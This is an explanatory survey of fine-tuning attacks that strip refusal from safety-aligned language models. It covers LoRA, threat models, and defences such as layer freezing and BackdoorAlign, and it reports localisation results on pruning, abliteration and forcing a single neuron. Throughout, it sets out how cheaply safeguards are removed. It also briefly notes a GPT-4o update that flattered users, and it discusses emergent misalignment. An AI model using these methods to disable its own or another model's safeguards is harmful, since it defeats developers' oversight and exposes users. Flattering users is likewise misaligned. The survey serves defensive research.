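# Fine-tuning attacks on safety-aligned language models: which parameters an attacker can change and what defences cover

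## What is a fine-tuning attack, and which parts of a model can it change?

A fine-tuning attack is further training that causes a safety-aligned language model to answer requests it used to refuse. Companies routinely fine-tune finished models, training them a little more on data such as their own support tickets to make them better at one job. An attacker follows the same procedure with harmful examples in the data. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, so the attacker can run the training on a rented machine. To attack a closed model, the attacker has to use a fine-tuning service, where customers upload data and the provider does the training.

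Some researchers, including Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, also count backdoors as fine-tuning attacks. A model with a backdoor misbehaves only when a hidden trigger appears in the request, whereas loss of refusal needs no trigger.

An attacker can change more of the model in some cases than in others, and the developer may have some control over how much. If refusal depended on a small part of the model, the developer could perhaps freeze that part and let everyone train the rest. Judging that idea requires knowing what the parts are.

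### Parameters and layers

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Most are in matrices, rectangular tables that the model multiplies its inputs by. OLMo-2-7B, an open model from the research institute AI2, has 7.3 billion parameters and a fairly typical layout, called a transformer.

The software cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The embedding matrix holds a vector of 4,096 numbers for each token in the vocabulary, and the software replaces each token in the text with its vector. The vectors then pass through 32 layers, each with two blocks. In the attention block, four matrices (query, key, value and output) determine what information each position receives from earlier positions. In the feed-forward block, three larger matrices transform the vector at each position separately. Each block adds its result to the vector and passes the sum on.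 After the last layer, the output matrix turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and those scores give the probabilities for the next token.

*Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) lists the model's dimensions, from which the division of its parameters follows (small scaling vectors left out):

| Part of OLMo-2-7B | Matrices | Parameters | Share |
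|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | one, 100,352 × 4,096 | 0.41 billion | 5.6% |
| Attention, 32 layers | four per layer, 4,096 × 4,096 | 2.15 billion | 29.4% |
| Feed-forward, 32 layers | three per layer, 4,096 × 11,008 | 4.33 billion | 59.3% |
| Output | one, 100,352 × 4,096 | 0.41 billion | 5.6% |

(Mixture-of-experts models replace the feed-forward block with many alternative ones, a few of which run on each token.)

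Training adjusts these numbers by small steps. The model reads a stretch of text and assigns some probability p to the token that really comes next. The loss is −log p, which is large when the model gave the right token little chance. The gradient states, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter went up slightly. An update then moves every parameter a little way in the opposite direction:

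new value = old value − learning rate × gradient

Freezing a parameter means skipping this subtraction for it. The model still uses the frozen parameter in every calculation, and gradients still pass through it to parameters in earlier layers. So if an attacker can train layers 0 to 9 but not layer 10, layer 10 still computes the same function, but its inputs may have changed a great deal.

### How a model comes to refuse

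A model pretrained on web text has learned to continue text but has no particular tendency to refuse requests. Developers train it to refuse afterwards. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (Akram, Yenugu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on example conversations, including harmful requests paired with polite refusals. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) comes next. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the developer trains the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimization, a newer method, omits the second model and trains the language model directly on pairs of better and worse answers.

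All of these safety training methods use gradient updates to change the same parameters that store the model's grammar and its knowledge of chemistry. They don't set aside any region for refusal, though refusal may still depend on some regions more than others. A fine-tuning attack also uses gradient updates, with the same loss as supervised safety training, −log p summed over the tokens of the target answer, but its target for a harmful request is the harmful answer instead of a refusal.

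### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

In full fine-tuning every parameter may change. It is the most permissive setting and an expensive one, because the training software has to store gradients and running averages for billions of numbers. One economy is to train some layers and freeze the others. Another, now very common, is low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced for ordinary customisation. LoRA leaves a weight matrix W as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

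W′ = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns and A has r rows and k columns, where r, the rank, is a small number such as 16. Training changes only A and B. B starts at zero, so the model's behaviour is unchanged at the outset. (In practice a constant multiplies BA.)

For a 4,096 by 4,096 attention matrix W at rank 16, B and A together hold 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 numbers, or 0.78% of the 16,777,216 in W. An adapter with such a pair for all four attention matrices in each of OLMo-2-7B's 32 layers has 16.8 million numbers, about as many as a single attention matrix and 0.23% of the model.

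Despite that small percentage, LoRA can make every entry of W′, the matrix the model computes with, differ from the frozen W. LoRA instead restricts the pattern of the change. The change BA makes depends on at most 16 independent directions in the incoming vector and can alter the outgoing vector in at most 16. Freezing a layer, by contrast, prevents any change to that layer but leaves the rest of the model unrestricted. Hu and colleagues also point out that applying LoRA to all the weight matrices comes close to full fine-tuning as the rank rises. After training, anyone can add BA into W and store the result as an ordinary matrix.

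### The first demonstrations, in 2023

Four groups showed in October and November 2023 how little training it takes to remove refusal. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained models for five passes over 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. They fully fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, but could access GPT-3.5 Turbo only through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, where the only setting they controlled was the number of passes. To test the models, they wrote 330 other harmful requests in 11 categories and had GPT-4 score each answer for harm from 1 to 5.

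Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples raised the share of answers with the maximum harmfulness score from 0.3% to 50.0% on the Llama model and from 1.8% to 88.8% on GPT-3.5 Turbo. With a hundred examples, the share reached 80.0% and 91.8%. The ten-example run took five gradient steps on Llama and cost less than $0.20 on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Two further results in the same work make it harder to defend a model by screening its training data. Ten examples that had no harmful content but trained the models to put obedience first produced rates of up to 72.1% on Llama and 87.3% on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Even without an attacker, one pass over Alpaca, an ordinary instruction dataset, raised the rates to 16.1% and 31.8%.

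In *Shadow Alignment*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) used full fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples to attack eight open models from five organisations. They tested the models on 200 questions about illegal activity, hate speech and malware, three categories they had kept out of the training data. The models answered between 0% and 25.5% of these questions before the attack and between 98% and 99.5% afterwards. They also varied the number of harmful examples used on Llama-2-13B-Chat, which Meta had put through five rounds of safety training on about 100,000 examples. The model answered 93.0% of the questions after training on 50 harmful examples, 99.5% after 100 and 100% after 500. Its average score on six capability benchmarks fell only from 55.8 to 55.1, so it remained useful to an attacker.

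LoRA was also enough to undo safety training. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, attacked the largest Llama 2 model with one GPU and a budget under $200. The original model refused 744 of the 783 requests in their own benchmark, while the fine-tuned model refused 5. The fine-tuned model also refused 5 of the 520 harmful instructions in AdvBench, a standard benchmark.

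*Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2023) did the same to GPT-4, then the strongest model available, using OpenAI's fine-tuning service and 340 examples. Harmful answers rose from 4 of 59 test prompts (6.8%) to 56 (94.9%). Three of the four prompts that the original GPT-4 answered were borderline cases, such as a request for an article promoting gambling. The test was small, but the increase is far too large to attribute to the sample size.

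Full fine-tuning, LoRA and training by the provider all removed most refusals. The four studies used different models, data and scoring, so comparing them does not show whether the attack is weaker when the attacker can change fewer parameters. Models were still this fragile in studies from 2026. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) used 100 examples and rank-16 LoRA to take six newer models from refusing at least 91% of harmful requests to refusing at most 6%. In *Learning to Stay Safe*, Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026) found that harmful fine-tuning raised the share of harmful requests answered from under 9% to about 97% on five models.

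### Refusal rate and attack success rate

Those figures mix two measures. The refusal rate is the share of harmful test requests that the model explicitly declines, and the attack success rate (ASR) is the share that it answers. Some scoring methods define one as 100% minus the other. For example, the keyword judge in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) counts a reply as a success if it has at least ten characters, contains none of 30 stock refusal phrases and is not an error or block message from the provider. This method is free and instant, which matters when there are about 215,000 replies to score. But it counts a reply that contains a refusal phrase and then complies as a refusal, and an unusually worded refusal as a success. In 2023, Yang and colleagues found models that first called a request illegal and then fulfilled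 it, so they checked answers by hand.

The larger difficulty is that many replies are neither refusals nor harmful answers. Lee and colleagues scored 91,090 replies to harmful requests twice, once by matching refusal phrases and once with Llama-Guard, a model that labels replies safe or unsafe. The two scores conflicted on 9,653 replies, more than a tenth. Llama-Guard labelled 8,917 of these safe although they contained no refusal phrase, and the other 736 unsafe although they contained one. One model, asked for a program to steal a company's data, repeated the request and added that this was highly illegal and unethical. That reply does not help an attacker, but it does not count towards the refusal rate either. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) uses a separate class, safe partial compliance, for replies that engage with a request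 but withhold the dangerous part.

Replies cut off by the length limit can also inflate the measured refusal rate. In *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* (2026), a model refused 5 of 100 harmless prompts, and another 21 replies hit the limit before reaching an answer. Counting every reply short of full compliance as a refusal would give a refusal rate of 26% instead of 5%.

The attack success rate (ASR) also depends on what the judge counts as harmful. Qi and colleagues counted only answers with the top harm score. Zhan and colleagues counted any answer that helped the user, even if it also urged them not to go ahead. The judge may also make mistakes. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), an automatic judge agreed with human raters on 94.8% of 97 replies, and all five of its mistakes overstated the attack's success.

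Heavy fine-tuning may damage a model's abilities along with its refusals, so a reply can comply with a request and still be useless. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) therefore grades replies from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing they are, and discards attacks that lower the model's score on a general knowledge and reasoning test by more than a tenth.

The choice of measure can change which defence looks best. Akram and colleagues compared several defences on the same attacked model. One kept the highest refusal rate, 50%, but another produced the least harmful text. They used ten prompts and a single run, so 50% is five refusals, and the ranking could easily change in a larger test.

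### The question in symbols

Call the model's parameters θ and split them into w, the writable set, which the attacker can change, and f, the frozen parameters, which stay at their released values f₀. Let H be the attacker's harmful examples, each a request x with an answer y. The attack looks for

w* = the w that minimises −Σ log p(y | x; w, f₀), summed over H

and leaves the attacker with the model (w*, f₀). This is the objective that Qi and colleagues wrote down for fine-tuning in general, with the change confined to w. Under full fine-tuning f is empty. If a developer freezes ten layers, f consists of those ten. Under LoRA all the released parameters belong to f, and w consists of the added matrices A and B.

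A defence that freezes parameters is a choice of f, and it works if the ASR of (w*, f₀) stays low at the doses an attacker can manage. The minimisation holds f₀ fixed and adjusts all the other parameters around it, so freezing the parameters that the original model used to refuse is not enough. The defence holds only if no setting of the other parameters makes the model answer harmful requests, or if training on H does not reach one.

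## Who can change which parameters?

Whoever runs the training decides which parameters go into the writable set w and which stay frozen in f. Sometimes that is a company training a model for a customer, and sometimes it is the attacker. Security researchers call an account of what an attacker can do, know and afford a threat model. Five come up repeatedly in work on fine-tuning attacks. The table starts with customers of a fine-tuning service, who leave the training to a provider, and ends with people who hold all the weights:

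| Attacker | Who chooses the writable set | Who chooses the training method and the loss | Defences still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer of a fine-tuning service who supplies only data | Provider | Provider, though customers can often adjust some settings | Before, during and after fine-tuning |
| Customer whose provider also freezes some parameters | Provider, who makes it smaller on purpose | Provider | The same, including the freeze |
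| User of a partially protected release | Developer withholds a small part, user chooses among the rest | User | Changes made before release, including the protected part |
| Holder of open weights | Attacker | Attacker | Changes made before release |
| Someone who edits or prunes open weights | Attacker | Attacker edits directly, with no training and no loss | Changes made before release, if they do more than hinder training |

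### Customers of a fine-tuning service

*Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes a user who uploads a dataset, a fraction p of which is harmful, but cannot control the training procedure or its settings. The provider picks the algorithm, may filter or alter the data, and serves the finished model from its own machines. *Surgery* (2026) points out that this makes the provider responsible for what the model produces.

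Commercial services give customers somewhat more control than that. According to Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, customers can choose between supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization and reinforcement fine-tuning, depending on the model, and can set the batch size, the number of passes over the data and a multiplier on the learning rate. Microsoft trains with LoRA. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* adds a choice of adapter size, which affects how many parameters the job trains. Neither company lists a setting for choosing which layers to train.

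Defences that act during training can weaken considerably as the number of passes over the data increases. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested four such defences while fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 harmful examples. With the best, which limits changes to the first tokens of an answer, the ASR rose from 4.6% after five passes to 26.4% after twenty. With the weakest, which mixes safety examples into the customer's data, it rose from 25.4% to 64.7%. The paper's threat model assumes that the attacker has no control over the optimisation, but a real customer who sets the number of passes can weaken these defences by increasing it.

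Microsoft's service requires at least ten training examples. In 2023, Qi and colleagues attacked GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten harmful examples and noticeably changed its responses. Microsoft tells customers that ten examples are too few to do this, which may well be true of ordinary customisation.

Thinking Machines' *Tinker*, a training service for open-weight models, is harder to classify. Thinking Machines runs the computation and restricts the trainable parameters to LoRA adapters, but the customer writes the loss function and the training loop. The customer can also download the result, after which Thinking Machines has no control over the model.

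OpenAI is closing the self-serve fine-tuning service used in the 2023 attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. It stopped taking new fine-tuning customers in May 2026, and existing customers cannot create new jobs from 6 January 2027. Their fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires the underlying base models.

A provider can limit which parameters an attacker can change by freezing some layers during fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues study this approach with an attacker who knows which layers are frozen. On Llama-3.1-8B, for example, they freeze the first 18 of 32 layers. Under LoRA, freezing a layer means giving it no adapter. The customer uploads data as before.

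### People who have the weights

In a partially protected release, users can train most of the weights while the developer tries to keep a small safety component fixed. *Gradient Immunity* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) mentions doing this by freezing the component, encrypting it or merging it with later computation. The user chooses the data, optimiser and software, so the developer can influence training only through the protected component and any changes it made to the other weights beforehand.

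When a developer releases ordinary open weights, an attacker can change every parameter. The attacker in *A Few Steps Further* (2026) also controls the data, the loss, the optimiser, the learning-rate schedule and the number of updates. Such an attacker may still choose to train only a small set of parameters, since LoRA uses fewer computing resources than full fine-tuning, but no one else can impose that limit.

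Developers also cannot take back an open-weight release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month, because people can keep using the copies they have.

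Someone with the weights can change them without training, either by setting selected weights to zero (pruning) or by calculating an edit directly. Abliteration, a well-known edit, removes from the weights a direction that the model's refusals depend on. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) tested abliteration on models protected with TAR and SEAM, two defences that developers apply before release to resist fine-tuning. It also tested prefilling, which supplies the opening words of the model's answer and changes no weights. These attacks had success rates of 16% to 96%, depending on the benchmark and the model.

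Someone who edits the weights directly can change no more parameters than anyone else who holds them. But editing does not involve minimising a loss and needs no harmful training examples, so a defence that only slows harmful training does not protect against it. An attacker can also edit first and train afterwards. *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (2026), which uses an image generator as its example, lists this as one way a real attacker may depart from the attack the developer simulated when preparing the model.

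### Which defences are possible at each stage

Surveys sort defences by when they act. Before release, a developer can change the safety training or the finished weights. During fine-tuning, whoever runs the training can add safety examples, change the loss, block part of each update or freeze parameters. After fine-tuning, someone can repair the model. *SLDR* (2026) lists the main kinds of repair: restoring particular parameters, undoing or pruning the changes, running a short round of new safety training, and intervening while the model answers.

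BackdoorAlign, a fine-tuning defence that Li and colleagues describe in their survey, depends on the provider running both the training and the finished model. The provider adds a few safety examples to the customer's data (11 are enough), each with the same secret string of 150 random tokens. The model learns to associate the string with safe answers, and the provider then puts the string before every request to the finished model. A customer who controlled either step could bypass the defence by leaving the safety examples out of the training data or the string out of the requests.

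Repairing a model after fine-tuning has the same weakness. Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *LoX* that an attacker who has just removed a model's refusals has no reason to run a program that restores them. Hossain and colleagues likewise conclude that defences during and after fine-tuning rely on central control of the process, and their benchmark for open-weight models focuses on defences that developers apply beforehand.

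Layer freezing is also a defence during fine-tuning, and *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) discusses it together with other limits on how parameters change. If layers are only marked as frozen in a file that anyone can edit, an attacker can remove the marking, so a developer can enforce a freeze only by running the training itself or by finding some way to lock the frozen layers in the released model.

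Even providers that control everything may prefer to act early. Akram and colleagues note that a filter can miss paraphrased or disguised examples, that privacy rules or contracts may prevent a provider from inspecting the data, and that data without overtly harmful content can still weaken refusal. A provider that discovers a damaged model may not know which examples caused the damage. Huang, Hu and colleagues add that repeating the safety training after every fine-tuning job would be expensive and might undo the customisation the customer wanted.

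Researchers make different assumptions about what a provider can see and do. *Antibody* (2026) assumes that the provider has full control over fine-tuning. *Safety Anchor* (2026) assumes that it has no access to the customer's training data, and Akram and colleagues assume that it acts only before any data arrives. A defence that has to read the data could therefore be used only in the first setting.

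An attacker who downloads open weights faces only the safeguards built into them. Examples include TAR and RepNoise, which try to harden the whole model, and removing dangerous material from the pretraining data. Filters that run alongside the model offer little protection, because anyone with the weights can switch them off.

Fine-tuning may still undo a protective change that remains in the model after download. The defence in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it, and the model became more harmful when the attacker raised the learning rate or trained for 20 passes. Casper and colleagues think enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that developers can only hope to make this laborious.

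### Accidental and deliberate loss of safety

Many people who weaken a model's refusals do so by accident. Huang, Hu and colleagues consider this the more common case on fine-tuning services, where a customer collects data that happens to include harmful content and doesn't, or can't, check it. The deliberate attacker they describe wants to get the provider into legal trouble by drawing harmful answers from a model on the provider's own servers. An attacker with open weights more likely wants the harmful answers themselves.

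Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety even when the data contains nothing harmful (p = 0). Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a dataset for writing database queries, and its ASR on harmful requests rose from 1.5% to 28.5% after five passes and to 45.0% after twenty. Training on mathematics problems raised the ASR less, to 14.5% after twenty passes. Hossain and colleagues call such side effects "accidental tampering" and reserve "malicious tampering" for cases where someone intends to induce harmful or unrestricted behaviour.

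Defences applied during or after fine-tuning require a provider to control the process only when the person training the model can't be trusted to use them. A company that downloads an open model to train it on its own records, for example, can mix in safety examples or repair the model afterwards, and would usually want to.

Some defences work when harmful data is included by mistake but fail against an attacker. Lee and colleagues froze the first 18 layers of Llama-3.1-8B and trained adapters on mixtures of ordinary and harmful data. When 5% of the data was harmful, the model still refused 74% to 92% of harmful test requests and the adapter learned its task. When 15% was harmful, the model refused only 8% to 14%. An honest customer might plausibly upload data with a few per cent of harmful content by mistake, but an attacker can use more.

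Perin and colleagues found something similar when they mixed a few safety examples into the training data of a Llama-2-7B model. When the data was Dolly, an ordinary instruction dataset, the safety examples lowered the attack success rate (ASR) after fine-tuning from 52% to 0%. When it was 100 explicitly harmful examples, adding three safety examples lowered the ASR only from 63% to 57%. The defence did much better against another deliberate attack, which uses data that trains the model to put obedience first. There, one safety example lowered the ASR from 84.3% to 14%. A defence that fails against the most direct attack may therefore still stop a subtler one.

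### One phrase for several writable sets

Researchers use "fine-tuning attack" for almost all of these situations. Four recent definitions differ in what they let the attacker do:

| Source | In its own words | Writable set |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | The attacker "cannot modify the underlying model architecture, loss function, or optimization process" | Whatever the provider trains |
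| Akram and colleagues | The attacker "controls only the uploaded fine-tuning data" | Whatever the provider trains |
| Perin and colleagues | "modifying model weights with an arbitrary fine-tuning procedure", or using a provider's service | Any parameters, or whatever the provider trains |
| Li and colleagues | The attacker "manipulates the fine-tuning dataset, parameter increments, adapters, or training interfaces" | Anything from the provider's choice to the whole model |

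Li and colleagues also distinguish four types of access. An attacker may add malicious examples to training data without touching the parameters, read and modify the weights directly, publish a malicious adapter for other people to download and merge, or upload data to a fine-tuning service and observe only the output. The type of access doesn't reliably indicate the size of the writable set. Whoever does the training determines that set, both when an attacker corrupts a dataset and when a customer uploads one. The adapter's publisher can write only to the adapter, but may have trained it in any way they liked. The four types also don't distinguish a provider that trains every layer from one that freezes some.

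An attacker who holds open weights can change them directly, whereas a customer of a fine-tuning service supplies data, which the provider's software uses to update whichever weights the provider has chosen. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes harmful fine-tuning as letting attackers "directly alter model weights", which can mislead because it fits only the first case.

In Zhang and colleagues' test, BackdoorAlign held the ASR on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 10.0% after five passes over the harmful data, against 95.5% without a defence. Someone could fairly report that it withstands a short fine-tuning attack through a service. A reader who applied that claim to open weights would be wrong, because the attacker would never install the defence.

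### What fixes a threat model

A reader needs six pieces of information to know which attacks a result covers:

- **Writable set.** This includes any limit on where the attacker can add an adapter, as well as which of the released parameters can change.
- **Update method.** Full fine-tuning, LoRA and direct editing are different attacks, and the loss, learning rate and number of passes also matter.
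- **Data and dose.** A customer of a service has reason to hide harmful examples among ordinary ones, because the provider can reject a job that is entirely harmful. A holder of open weights has no such worry, so Hossain and colleagues ran several attacks that were originally designed for concealment with 100% harmful data.
- **Compute.** A defence may hold for a few dozen updates and fail after a few thousand.
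- **Knowledge of the defence.** BackdoorAlign uses random tokens partly so that customers can't guess the secret string. An attacker who knew it could design data around it.
- **Whether the model must stay useful.** In *A Few Steps Further*, an attack fails if the model loses its fluency or general ability. On that definition a defence can also succeed by making harmful training ruin the model.

Lee and colleagues' freezing experiments and *Gradient Immunity* both test a model with a part that the attacker can't change, and their threat models look alike until one fills in the list:

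| Item | Lee and colleagues, layer freezing | Huang, Zeng and colleagues, partially protected release |
|---|---|---|
| Writable set | Adapters in the layers above the frozen ones (layers 18 to 31 on Llama-3.1-8B) | All weights except the protected component |
| Update method | Supervised fine-tuning with rank-16 LoRA, plus a version that trains the unfrozen weights themselves | Supervised fine-tuning, with the attacker's choice of optimiser and software |
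| Data and dose | 5 to 100 harmful examples, alone or mixed with ordinary data | About 100 examples, all harmful |
| Compute | Enough for short runs on those examples | For example, one GPU with 80 GB of memory |
| Knowledge of the defence | Attacker knows which layers are frozen | Attacker sees the whole architecture but may not delete, bypass, replace or separately retrain the protected component |
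| Must the model stay useful? | With mixed data, the adapter should also learn its ordinary task | Yes, it should do at least as well as before on harmless benchmarks |

The doses are similar and both attackers know a lot about the defence. The important difference is who controls the training. In Lee and colleagues' setting the provider runs it, so the attacker cannot unfreeze a layer. In *Gradient Immunity* the user has the model on their own machine, so the protected component stays in place only if the developer's hardening works.

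Huang, Zeng and colleagues exclude attacks on the component because they expect them to require far more resources than ordinary fine-tuning, and because an attacker with such resources could train a separate harmful model instead. They may be right about a component that the developer has encrypted or thoroughly merged into the rest of the network, but this is much less obvious for an extra layer that a user can find and delete. Their experiments don't test such attacks, so a low ASR doesn't show that the component is hard to remove.

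## Which parameters does refusal depend on, and how few need to change to lose it?

A developer who wants to protect refusal by freezing part of a model has to decide which part. Researchers look for candidates with localisation experiments: they change one set of parameters or internal values, leave everything else alone, and check whether the model still refuses. The sets they find can be very small, in one case a single neuron. The experiments can support three different claims:

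- Changing a set is *sufficient to break refusal* if some new values for it, with the rest unchanged, make the model answer harmful requests.
- A set is *necessary for refusal* if the model stops refusing once the set's contribution is gone. This is a stronger claim, because removing a part is only one of many ways to change it.
- A set is *sufficient for refusal* if adding it to a model that doesn't refuse makes that model refuse.

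### Scoring weights and setting them to zero

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, gave every weight in two Llama-2-Chat models a score:

importance = |weight × gradient of the loss for that weight|

Researchers scored each weight by estimating how much the loss would change if that weight were zero. They computed the scores once on 420 harmful instructions paired with refusals, and once on ordinary instructions and answers. They then set to zero the weights that ranked high for refusals but not for ordinary answers.

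On Llama-2-7B-Chat, zeroing less than 3% of the weights raised the attack success rate (ASR) to close to 100%. Average accuracy on six benchmarks fell from 58% but stayed above 50%, which is a moderate loss, since guessing would score about 37%.

Sparing the shared weights kept the model usable. When Wei and colleagues instead zeroed the weights with the highest refusal scores, refusal disappeared but accuracy fell to about 35%, no better than guessing. A model has to process a request about fraud before it can refuse it, and it uses many of the same weights to process everything else. Refusal therefore depends on far more than 3% of the weights, and the 3% is the portion an attacker can delete and still have a working model.

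They also tried removing ranks. One can write a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix as a sum of 4,096 simpler matrices, each of which produces output along a single direction, and Wei and colleagues call these its ranks. They found the main output directions for refusals and for ordinary answers, and subtracted

ΔW = (I − Πᵤ) Πₛ W

from each weight matrix W. Here Πₛ keeps only the main refusal directions, and I − Πᵤ discards whatever overlaps with the directions for ordinary answers. In one setting this raised the ASR to 71% on plain requests, and to 97% on requests with an added string of text optimised to defeat refusal. Accuracy stayed at 58%. The change involved fewer than 100 ranks per matrix, about 2.5%, so a LoRA adapter could hold it.

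A third method, probing, was worse at finding the parameters that refusal depends on. Each layer divides its attention among parallel units called heads. Wei and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of each of Llama-2-7B-Chat's 1,024 heads, and more than half of the classifiers distinguished harmful from harmless instructions over 95% of the time. Yet deleting the heads with the most accurate classifiers weakened refusal less than deleting the weights chosen by score, for the same loss in the model's accuracy. A head can therefore contain information about harm even if refusal doesn't depend on that head.

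Karamat and Chamon (2026), in *How Fragile Is On-Device Language Model Safety?*, looked for a smaller set. They study models that run on phones and similar devices, where someone might corrupt the stored weights through hardware faults. They scored each weight in Llama-2-7B-Chat by its size times the typical size of its input, and again dropped the weights that mattered for ordinary answers. They then zeroed the selected weights in different parts of the model:

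| Where they zeroed weights | Share of all weights | ASR | Capability score (52.2% before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All matrices | 2.95% | 91% | 47.1% |
| Feed-forward matrices | 1.87% | 86% | 49.7% |
| Feed-forward and attention output matrices | 0.23% | 58% | 51.3% |
| Feed-forward output matrices | 0.19% | 53% | 51.6% |
| Attention output matrices | 0.04% | 20% | 52.0% |

(The output matrix of each block is the one that writes the block's result back into the vector passing between layers.)

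Karamat and Chamon identify the feed-forward output matrices as the most safety-sensitive part, but the attention output matrices did at least as well per weight, reaching 20% with about a fifth as many weights. They simulated the faults, and 0.19% of this model is still about 13 million weights, far more than a hardware fault would plausibly hit. They leave a comparison with randomly chosen weights to future work, so it is hard to say how much of the effect comes from careful selection.

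Both studies test whether particular weights are necessary for refusal, since zeroing a weight removes its contribution. They share two weaknesses. They count any reply without a refusal phrase as a successful attack, and they use only Llama-2-Chat models.

### Removing one direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked at the vector that passes from layer to layer instead of at the weights. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the vectors for each group, and subtracted one average from the other. Doing this at every layer, and at each of the last few token positions, gave a set of candidate directions. They kept the candidate that worked best on separate prompts. Call it r, scaled to length 1. To remove it from a vector x, they subtracted the part of x that lies along r:

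x′ = x − r(r·x)

Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction at every layer and every token in 13 open models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The models had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions before the change, and they answered many of them afterwards. Adding the direction at a single layer made models refuse harmless requests. One refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous. They therefore call the direction both necessary and sufficient for refusal.

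An attacker can make the same change permanent by editing the weights, which is the basis of abliteration. The edit costs less than $5 for a 70-billion-parameter model.

The edit targets only one direction out of 4,096, but it can change far more than 3% of the weights because it applies to every matrix that writes into the vector: the embedding and the output matrices of all the attention and feed-forward blocks. In a model with OLMo-2-7B's dimensions, those matrices hold 2.4 billion parameters, about a third of the total, and the edit can alter nearly all of them slightly. A developer can't freeze the refusal direction like a layer, because it isn't stored in any small group of parameters.

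The direction also matters more in some models than in others. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the edited Qwen-7B had an ASR of 79.2% with its default system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and 74.8% without it. The edited Llama-2-70B had an ASR of 62.9% without its system prompt but only 4.4% with it, so it can evidently refuse without the direction when the system prompt is present. *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* removed up to 12 directions fitted to violence, sexual content and hate from a much larger model, which still refused some requests on those topics.

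### Forcing one neuron

The smallest set found so far is a single neuron, reported in *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (Kazemi, Chegini and Safi, 2026). A neuron here is one of the intermediate numbers that a feed-forward block computes. In each of seven Qwen3 and Llama-3.1 models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, Kazemi and colleagues held one neuron at a fixed value while the model read the request and wrote its answer. The models then answered an average of 91.7% of 100 harmful requests. Removing the refusal direction from every layer of the same models gave 93.1%.

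Kazemi and colleagues' experiment shows that changing one neuron is enough to break refusal, but not that refusal depends on that neuron. Testing whether it does would require switching the neuron off and seeing whether refusal disappears. Instead, they set its value to between about 3 and 35 times its usual size on harmful requests, with the opposite sign. A neuron affects the rest of the model by adding a fixed vector, multiplied by the neuron's value, to the vector passing between layers. Forcing it to an extreme value therefore adds a large constant signal at every token, which may overwhelm refusal signals from elsewhere. In Qwen3-14B, Kazemi and colleagues also found two other neurons that could each be used to break refusal.

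Forcing the neuron also lowered scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, by 8.8 points on average and by 18.2 points for Llama-3.1-70B. A version that adjusts the value to each request lowered them by only 0.6 points on average and still produced an attack success rate of 90.4%.

### Training a very small adapter

Training can also change behaviour through very few parameters, but the best-known demonstration concerns emergent misalignment, not refusal. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on bad answers in one narrow area, such as risky financial advice, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated, innocent questions. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes work from 2025 in which Turner and colleagues produced this effect with a single rank-1 LoRA adapter. On one of OLMo-2-7B's feed-forward matrices, such an adapter would have 4,096 + 11,008 = 15,104 trainable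 numbers, or 0.0002% of the model.

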